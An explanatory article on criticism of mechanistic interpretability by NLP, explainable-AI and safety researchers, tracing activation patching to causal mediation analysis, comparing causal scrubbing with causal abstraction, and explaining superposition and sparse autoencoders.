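# Criticism of the evidence behind mechanistic interpretability by NLP, explainable-AI and safety researchers

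## What is the dispute, and who are the two research communities?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal components and computations. The name also refers to the community that has formed around this work since 2020, many of whose members joined because they were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had already been studying the insides of language models for several years. Their work is called NLP interpretability.

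Since 2023, members of the older community have publicly complained that the newer one rediscovers their methods, often gives them no credit, and skips checks they had already learned to make. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the wider field that builds and tests explanations of machine-learning models, also have objections, as do some AI-safety researchers. The dispute is partly about credit and partly about evidence, and the two are connected because people who do not know an earlier literature are also unlikely to know which of its results later turned out to be wrong.

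### The basic vocabulary

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, so they vary with the input while the weights stay the same. Most language models are now transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that move information between positions in a text, for example from a noun to a verb that has to agree with it.

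A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in some form, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by altering an activation or removing a component and checking whether the output changes.

In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a property that a person can recognise and that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a well-known case from the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input. The circuit they identified spans five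 early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge filters feed line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. The team tested whether the neurons responded only to certain curved objects by showing them synthetic curves in different colours and fills. One member also set the weights of an artificial version of the circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original did.

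### How two communities came to study the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give the fullest history of the split in *Mechanistic?*, a paper for BlackboxNLP, the main workshop on NLP interpretability. They date the first focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural language models to about 2016, when most such models were recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers. Interest rose quickly once transformers replaced them. BlackboxNLP first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), NLP's main professional body. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference. By then NLP researchers had studied models using attention maps, probes, the geometry of word representations and single neurons, and had argued over the weaknesses of each method.

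Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Image classification dominated machine learning in 2020. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference. For vision researchers, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output. Several groups had already published evidence that these maps could mislead. Olah, who had moved from Google Brain to start OpenAI's interpretability team, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his analysis of circuits from other interpretability work. He later recalled a senior colleague who had dismissed all interpretability because of saliency maps, and said he wanted such sceptics to reconsider.

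In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" to March 2020, in the "Circuits" series on the online journal Distill. They date the turn to language models to December 2021, after researchers from that series had moved to the AI company Anthropic and when BlackboxNLP was already three years old. They grant that the new approach was novel and important in vision, but say that in language it continued what NLP researchers were already doing. They make a partial exception for induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022. Given the sequence "ABABA", these attention heads find an earlier "A" and attend to whatever followed it, which lets the model predict "B". Earlier studies had described heads one at a time, while the Anthropic study explained how pairs of them interact.

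On this account, the newcomers did bring a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. Until about mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication, arguing that it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers therefore did not know that the community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that its members may have read NLP researchers' silence on the forums as lack of interest. Papers described as mechanistic interpretability reached a major academic conference in 2023, and ICML hosted a workshop under that name in 2024. Even so, according to the slides, members of the community rarely came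 to ACL venues or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. One obstacle was the ACL's rules on preprints, which discouraged submissions until the ACL changed them.

An ordinary academic literature search would miss much of the work on mechanistic interpretability. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science database and found 23 publications from 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that the first figure is too low, because such databases do not cover blogs and forums and many relevant papers never use the term.

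Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral, since Saphra's own papers from 2019 and 2020 belong to the NLP literature that they say newcomers overlooked. They did discuss their paper with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher. They say they sorted people by how the lead authors entered the field and whom those authors work with. That rule suits a history of two social groups, but it is a poor way to tell whether two methods are the same.

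### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The same history explains why researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate two technical senses of the word from two cultural ones, and a 2022 paper shows how much these senses can differ. In it, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for locating and editing factual associations in a GPT model. They located the associations by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run to see how the output changes.

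| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does the ROME paper count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | Yes: it intervenes on internal activations |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | No, by Nanda's sorting of 2022 |
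| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, above all on language models | Yes |

Nanda's sorting appeared in his popular guide to the field, where he avoided a strict definition and said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He listed activation patching as a mechanistic technique and credited the ROME paper with it, but did not class the paper itself as mechanistic interpretability. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wondered in a 2024 post whether the label was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

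A few researchers want an even narrower technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, one that requires a study to trace the complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude the work on induction heads, one of the community's best-known results, because it covers only part of the path. Meanwhile, the community has adopted gradient-based attribution, which is related to the saliency methods Olah had wanted to distance his work from.

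Later writers have not agreed on a definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses the term broadly, including earlier NLP and vision work. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it strictly, requiring explanations to be falsifiable and to give the causal process from end to end. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to the narrow technical sense, asking that a study engage with a model's internals and support causal claims through interventions. An ordinary probe fails the second condition, but it can pass if the researcher uses the direction it found to alter the model. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and its work remains largely qualitative.

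How much a criticism covers depends on which sense of "mechanistic interpretability" is meant. The complaint that probing studies lack causal evidence applies to the broad technical sense but hardly to the narrow one, which excludes such studies. The complaint about missing citations makes sense only against the narrow cultural group, because it faults researchers for not reading earlier work.

### The public complaints of 2023 and 2024

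The charge that mechanistic interpretability rediscovers earlier work took shape on social media, in posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a new paper important but regretted that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper on distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words appear. He thought the ability under discussion was "likely not new", though he allowed that current models probably have it to a much higher degree. Shauli Ravfogel, the sharpest critic of the four, wrote that earlier researchers had published many of a certain post's claims, apart from those about its autoencoder, which he suspected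 was unnecessary for many of the findings. The post acknowledged little of that earlier work, which he called "not atypical".

These remarks are good evidence that respected NLP researchers held this view and were annoyed enough to say so. But they are only a few sentences long, and they contain no side-by-side comparison of methods and no count of how often mechanistic papers cite the older work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also chose which posts to reproduce.

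The target is not always clear either. Belinkov's post names Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks and evidently concerns their work on representation engineering, which looks for high-level concepts in a model's activations. Kästner and Crook point out that Zou and colleagues presented that approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Even if Belinkov's complaint about the paper is fair, it counts against mechanistic interpretability only if the name covers safety-minded researchers in general, whatever they call their methods. Michael Saxon, who also posted, agreed that many people who study language models ignore the ACL literature, but he put part of the blame on his own side, criticising policies that had made it harder for junior NLP researchers to publicise their preprints.

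Two later surveys describe the dispute in milder terms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeat the charge of "rediscovering" but conclude that the clash led to a productive dialogue. Their account of the split relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is not independent evidence. They also cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the view that both communities shared the goal of AI safety, whereas the original history associates the fear of existential risk with the newer group.

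Saphra is also one of 27 co-authors on the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes once scattered communities as increasingly converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Its history of the field begins with work from 1969 on what simple networks can represent and Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations, and it places the NLP probing studies of the 2010s in the same line as the Distill articles. Barez and colleagues agree with the critics on several points. They trace sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, directly to decades of research on sparse coding. They compare recent circuit discovery to studies from the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. They also write that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility when rigorous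 tests are needed.

### Three groups of critics

The dispute began when NLP researchers charged that the newer community had reinvented probing, causal intervention and sparse representations, often without giving credit, and had omitted the baselines and controls that others had learned to use after earlier failures.

XAI researchers are more concerned with whether the explanations are true and whether anyone can use them. Saliency maps looked convincing and then failed simple tests, and these critics think circuits and learned features should face similar tests. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including the XAI researchers Cynthia Rudin and Himabindu Lakkaraju, mention sparse autoencoders alongside older attribution methods. They think people often generate such explanations and then discard them, without any effect on real work. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, by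 contrast, fault mainstream XAI for explaining single decisions in single contexts, and they urge its researchers to take up the mechanistic approach.

The third group is AI-safety researchers who doubt that the field is producing what safety needs. They say it lacks benchmarks, relies on hand-picked examples and spends too long on toy problems. Some also share the NLP researchers' complaint. Stephen Casper, who posts on the forums as scasper, has objected to redundant work done in isolation.

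The groups overlap, and critics often work with the people they criticise. Casper co-authored the research agenda *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and researchers from Anthropic. Belinkov, who complained that others ignored the NLP literature, co-authored the ROME paper. In his guide, Nanda credits activation patching to that paper.

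## Did activation patching reinvent causal mediation analysis?

Critics who accuse mechanistic interpretability of reinventing earlier work can easily point to activation patching, which swaps activations between runs of a model. NLP researchers published the same operation in 2020, and statisticians had defined the quantity it measures well before that. Whether the example supports the charge depends on what the later researchers knew, whom they credited and what they added.

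### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug treats a disease but gives some patients headaches, and those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including any effect of the aspirin. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin. Causal mediation analysis answers this kind of question by splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not.

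Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used the drug example to define both parts. Let r be the reference condition (no drug) and x the new condition (drug). Y(x) is the patient's outcome with the drug, and Z(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take with the drug. The two conditions can also be mixed. Y(r, Z(x)) is the outcome for a patient who gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. With E for the average over patients, the definitions are:

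- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(r)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x, Z(r))] − E[Y(r)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(r, Z(x))] − E[Y(r)]

The direct effect is the result of giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level. The indirect effect is the result of withholding the drug and changing only the aspirin. Pearl needed this second definition because holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect effect. The drug still acts directly, whatever the experimenter fixes.

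The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily in nonlinear models such as neural networks. Pearl proved a weaker relation that always holds, in which the total effect of moving from r to x equals the indirect effect of that move minus the direct effect of moving from x back to r.

Medical researchers can rarely measure the indirect effect as defined, because they would need to know how much aspirin each untreated patient would have taken if treated, and a patient cannot be in both groups. Much of the literature on mediation therefore concerns the assumptions that let researchers estimate these effects anyway. This difficulty does not arise with a neural network, since a researcher can run the same sentence through it any number of times and set any activation to any value.

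Pearl was not the first to define these effects either. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted a definition of the direct effect that Robins and Sander Greenland had published in 1992, and renamed it from "pure" to "natural". Pearl acknowledges in a footnote to his paper that the two epidemiologists had used essentially the same criterion.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

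In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of a language model as mediators between its input and its output. Probes could not give them causal evidence, and tests on constructed sentences revealed little about which internal parts produce a model's behaviour. As a test case, they studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

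A typical prompt was "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues divided the probability that the next word is "he" by the probability that it is "she". In their worked example, these were about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

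To measure the indirect effect of a single neuron, they kept the word "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Any change in the ratio must then have passed through the neuron. This procedure is the same as activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112.28 in the trained GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a randomly initialised copy, so the bias came from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing every neuron at once, and more than half of those neurons were in the word-embedding layer and the first hidden layer.

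To study attention heads, the researchers used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect ran through each head. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads together matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

They found that neurons that look unimportant when patched one at a time can matter a great deal in combination. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the joint effect in every model.

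The averages need some care because they are ratios of ratios, so a prompt with a very small starting value can produce a very large effect. In GPT-2 small, the average was about 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male. Vig and colleagues reported that their findings held under other measures. The results were less consistent for masked language models such as BERT, which predict missing words rather than the next word.

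Vig and colleagues cited Pearl as well as Robins and Greenland for the theory, and credited earlier NLP researchers who had intervened on a model's internal states. In 2018, for example, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had used a probe's gradients to adjust the hidden states of a recurrent network, without copying activations from another run. Vig and colleagues described their paper as a first attempt to interpret NLP models with mediation analysis, and suggested that later researchers study effects along specific paths.

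### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used the same kind of swap to ask a different question in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "three children are not holding plants" implies "three children are not holding flowers". Without the "not", the inference runs the other way, from flowers to plants. A simple algorithm gets all such cases right by working out which of the two words is more general, then reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

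Geiger and colleagues had a version of BERT that solved the task, and they wanted to know whether it worked the same way. If it did, some vector inside the model would store the relation between the two words, and the model would use that vector to reach its answer. They ran the model on one example while replacing a vector with the one computed at the same location for another example, which they called an interchange intervention. The answer should stay the same if the two examples have the same word relation and flip if they have opposite relations.

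Geiger and colleagues considered 36 locations, picked the most promising after a random trial, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. The model behaved as the algorithm predicts on four subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since random effects would be expected to yield fewer than 10⁻⁸ subsets of more than 20 examples. Still, the largest subset contains under 4% of the data, and the title accordingly claims only that the model *partially* embeds the theory. A fuller search might have found larger subsets, because their greedy search does not check every possibility and they ran the full set of swaps at only one location.

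They cited both Pearl and Vig and colleagues, so the two NLP lines of work were connected from the start. Mediation analysis uses the swap to measure how much of an effect passes through a component, while an interchange intervention uses it to test whether the component carries the value that a particular algorithm would assign to it. The researcher therefore has to write the algorithm down before running an interchange intervention.

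Geiger and colleagues admitted in 2020 that their method lacked a formal basis. They supplied one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. The researcher looks for an alignment between variables in the algorithm and locations in the network, makes the same swap in both, and checks whether their outputs agree. Because a swap that changes nothing is weak evidence, the analysis concentrates on input pairs where the swap should change the answer. If every corresponding swap gave the same result in both, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler model that keeps the network's causal structure.

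### Activation patching and the ROME paper

Activation patching, as mechanistic interpretability researchers usually describe it, needs three runs of the model:

1. Run a "clean" prompt on which the model gives the answer of interest, and save its activations.
2. Run a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a different answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one and let the later layers compute as usual.

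In an invented example, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", and the score is the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris". The clean prompt scores 3 and the corrupted prompt scores −1. When the researcher copies one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, the score rises from −1 to 2, which restores (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75% of the difference.

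In Pearl's terms, the corrupted prompt is the reference condition r, the clean prompt is x, the component is the mediator Z and the score is the outcome Y. The total effect is Y(x) − Y(r) = 3 − (−1) = 4. The patched score is Y(r, Z(x)) = 2, because the prompt stays at its reference value while the mediator takes the value it would have had under x. The indirect effect is therefore 2 − (−1) = 3, and the 75% is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, so the older definition covers the whole patching calculation.

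But the definition exposes an ambiguity in the 75% figure. Suppose the researcher patches in the other direction, running the clean prompt and inserting the component's corrupted activation, and the score falls from 3 to 1. By that measure the component accounts for 2/4, or 50%, of the effect, and both figures are correct. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020), a statistics paper, describes both ways of splitting a total effect and gives their names. Inserting the clean activation into the corrupted run gives the "pure" indirect effect, and inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run gives the "total" indirect effect. The two can differ whenever the component interacts with the rest of the model. For instance, if two components carry the same information, restoring either one may recover the answer, while corrupting only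 one may do little harm.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), known as the ROME paper, brought the method to a wide audience. The researchers wanted to find where a model stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicts "Seattle". They corrupted this prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", rather than by using a second sentence. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They called the procedure causal tracing.

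Their formulas are Pearl's, averaged over facts. The total effect is how much more probable the right answer is in the clean run than in the corrupted run. The indirect effect is how much that probability rises when one clean state is restored in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last word-piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. The indirect effect of the MLP modules, which process each position separately, reached 6.6 points at that word-piece, against 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that the MLP modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

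The three experiments line up as follows.

| Pearl's term | Vig and colleagues | Invented patching example | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference condition r | "The nurse said that" | The Louvre prompt | The prompt with noise added to the subject |
| New condition x | "The man said that" | The Colosseum prompt | The intact prompt |
| Mediator Z | A neuron | A component | A hidden state at one layer and position |
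| Outcome Y | Probability of "he" divided by that of "she" | Preference for "Rome" over "Paris" | Probability of the correct answer |
| How they report the indirect effect | Proportional change from Y(r) | Share of the total effect | Difference in probability |

The differences in the last row affect the size of the reported numbers and nothing else about the intervention.

Meng and colleagues openly introduced causal tracing as a use of causal mediation analysis, citing both Pearl and Vig and colleagues when they first mentioned it. They cited Vig and colleagues again when they explained the method and discussed related work. They also credited Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, who had applied a similar method to grammatical agreement in 2021. Their discussion of related work omits Geiger and colleagues, whose swaps were an equally early precedent. They also overstated the method's novelty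 slightly in one sentence, where they described causal tracing as extending the earlier ideas by letting researchers measure indirect effects explicitly. Vig and colleagues had already done this for neurons and attention heads.

Parts of the paper were still new. The earlier mediation study looked at neurons and heads, while causal tracing covered whole hidden states at every layer and position, which let Meng and colleagues follow a fact through the network. More important, they acted on the result by rewriting the weights of a single MLP module so that the model associated the Space Needle with Paris. Edits worked best at the middle layers and the last word-piece of the subject, the locations causal tracing had identified. The appeal of that test is clear without mediation theory, and it made the paper influential beyond the technique itself.

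### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything that comes after it. A researcher studying how components work together may need to isolate the effect of one attention head on a particular later head.

Wang and colleagues needed this for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Their account of the algorithm has three steps: find the two names, detect which one occurs twice, and predict the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which also shows that patching only part of an activation can mislead, gives more detail on one step. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads, produce the signal that steers the model away from the repeated name. Most of that signal concerns position, and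 in effect it tells later heads to ignore the name in the first or second place. (In a sentence like the example, either name can come first.)

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the scores that the model gives to possible next words. They looked for the heads that affected those scores, then for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They used an intervention they called path patching, which changes what one component sends along a chosen route and leaves the other routes unchanged. They then checked the circuit by removing heads from the model, and reported that it performed much better on their tests than a naive alternative but failed the hardest ones.

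Pearl had described the same kind of intervention in 2001 under the name path-specific effects. In his example, a variable X influences Z, W and Y, and Z feeds into both W and Y. To isolate the route from X through Z and W to Y, Pearl lets Z respond to the change in X but passes the new value of Z only to W, while Y still receives the old value. Path patching similarly sends a changed signal to one later head and the original signal to the rest of the network.

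The idea was hard to use in Pearl's setting because researchers cannot compute the effect in the example from ordinary data, even under assumptions that make simpler direct and indirect effects computable. Pearl left the general question as an open problem for readers. In a neural network, researchers can calculate the effect because they have every intermediate value and every function that uses it.

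In 2020, Vig and colleagues recommended path-specific effects as a promising next step. Early in 2022, months before Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study, Meng and colleagues froze MLP modules at their corrupted values to see how much of an effect reached the output without passing through them. They described this as a way of examining path-specific effects and cited Pearl. Wang and colleagues therefore had predecessors for the intervention. Their contribution was to use it repeatedly as a search procedure, which produced a detailed account of the way many heads cooperate on a natural-language task.

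### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A stronger candidate for independent rediscovery is causal scrubbing, which the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. It tests a complete hypothesis about how part of a network works. The hypothesis must state which components matter and which property of the input each one carries. If a component only registers whether a sentence contains "not", for example, replacing its activation with one from any other sentence that contains "not" should not affect the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network, working back from the output, and replaces the activations of components that the hypothesis leaves out with activations from unrelated inputs. If the model still performs as well, the hypothesis passes the test.

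This resembles the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues closely. Both methods begin with a proposed algorithm, match its parts to parts of the network, and copy activations between inputs to test the match. The differences concern which swaps they use:

| | Causal abstraction | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | Yes, and the answer should stay the same | Yes, and performance should hold up |
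| Swaps between inputs that the hypothesis treats as different | Yes, and the answer should change as the algorithm predicts | No |
| Components the hypothesis leaves out | Usually keep their original activations | Receive activations from unrelated inputs |
| Evidence for the hypothesis | Agreement between algorithm and network, swap by swap | Average performance on the task |

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can therefore each catch errors that the other misses. Causal scrubbing disrupts all the components outside the hypothesis together, so performance should fall if one of them matters. An interchange intervention at a single location does not disrupt them, and may never reveal that the hypothesis left out something important. But causal scrubbing never checks that changing a variable changes the output in the predicted direction. It also cannot reject a hypothesis that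 treats every difference between inputs as important, because such a hypothesis allows no swaps.

The operation in causal scrubbing is a special case of the one in causal abstraction, but the two have different standards of success. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which extends the earlier work theoretically, defines recursive interchange interventions, in which a variable takes the value it would have had if another interchange had already taken place. The nested swaps in causal scrubbing fit that definition. However, under the strict definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), an algorithm abstracts a network only if the two match for every input and every corresponding intervention. A network can keep a good average score under scrubbing without meeting that condition.

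*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* appeared more than a year before causal scrubbing, so it clearly has priority for the general idea. It is harder to tell from the similarity alone whether Redwood's researchers arrived at the idea independently. Someone in the safety community, writing on its own forum, pointed to the papers by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts and suggested that causal scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort, but admitted to not having looked very closely. The comment is evidence that the safety community was poorly acquainted with this literature, but only weak evidence about what the developers of causal scrubbing knew.

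### Reinvention, credit and later usage

In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe correct Nanda's attribution of activation patching to the ROME paper. They state that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply it to neural networks. The correction is fair, but it shows a different fault from the one critics often allege. The ROME paper repeatedly cites the work of Vig and colleagues, its main predecessor, starting in its first pages. The credit was lost later, when a popular introduction summarised the paper.

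Belinkov was a lead author of the 2020 mediation study and a co-author of the ROME paper, so the ROME team knew the earlier work at first hand. Since Nanda did not count the ROME paper as mechanistic interpretability, the newer community seems to have renamed activation patching rather than reinvented it, after adopting it from academic work and losing track of where the academics had found it.

The loss of the earlier name led to missing citations, and it also gave readers who learned the technique as activation patching less reason to look up mediation analysis. There they would have learned that direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect, and that the two directions of patching measure different things. They would also have seen researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Perfect control over a network makes some of those assumptions unnecessary,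 but others remain, such as the choice of reference input.

The case for true reinvention is strongest for causal scrubbing and weakest for causal tracing. Path patching, as an intervention, falls between them, since Pearl had already defined the underlying effect and two groups had pointed towards using it in language models. The newer work mostly added applications. It searched for whole circuits, tested a causal claim by editing weights, and disrupted everything outside a hypothesis to see whether the hypothesis was complete. The older NLP work kept developing too. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned interchange interventions into a training objective, so that a network learns to match a chosen algorithm, and the 2023 work on alignments extended these interventions to information spread across many neurons.

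Recent papers name and credit the technique differently. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) cites Meng and colleagues for causal tracing but adds that it is essentially causal mediation analysis. *CAuSE* (2025), which generates explanations for classifiers that handle several kinds of input, follows Geiger and colleagues and calls the swap an interchange intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) places interchange interventions within the general theory of causal models, as a special case of setting a variable to a chosen value. The earlier names are still in use, especially where causal theory is part of the subject, but three papers are too few to tell whether people who enter the field through its guides and tutorials now learn them as well.

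## Did superposition and sparse autoencoders repeat earlier research on representations?

Activation patching had one clear precursor, which the ROME team cited. Superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has neurons, had several, because neuroscientists, mathematicians, NLP researchers and deep-learning researchers had each worked on parts of the idea. In 2023 Stephen Casper argued that AI-safety researchers were studying a problem others already knew as entanglement, and that many of their contributions to it were "not very novel". He also thought the new vocabulary had separated one generation of researchers from another.

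### Three features in two neurons

Researchers often find several meanings in a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and called such neurons polysemantic. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists several earlier observations of this, starting with a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that individual vision neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

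Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what they called superposition. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can usually distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

A small invented example shows the geometry. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and must store three features. It can give each feature a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

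- Feature A: (1, 0)
- Feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron now represents a single feature. The first goes up for A and down for B and C, while the second goes up for B and down for C. To recover the features, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer recovers each at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the layer outputs zero for all three.

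Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a layer that gives A and B a neuron each and always marks C as absent. If each feature is present half the time, superposition has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.50.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. Their network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then reconstructs the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were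 common. When the features were rare, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far they apply to real networks, where nobody knows the true features.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If a network does use superposition, a researcher sees only the activations and has to work out the directions. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by learning a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from which it can rebuild any activation using only a few at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, built theirs at Anthropic as follows, with x now standing for the activation:

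1. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present: f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ).
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions: x̂ = b_d + W_d f.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The rest, called an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to total feature activity and so pushes most features to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_d are the feature directions, and each must have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

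This procedure does not label the features. The researchers interpret each one afterwards by reading the text that activates it and checking which words it makes the model more likely to predict. Since training does not use the model's predictions, those effects provide a partly independent check.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. Its features were more specific than the neurons, and one responded to Arabic script. They then repeated the process on a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.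 Features that arose by chance in one training run would be unlikely to match this well, although matches are easier to find between two models with the same design and data.

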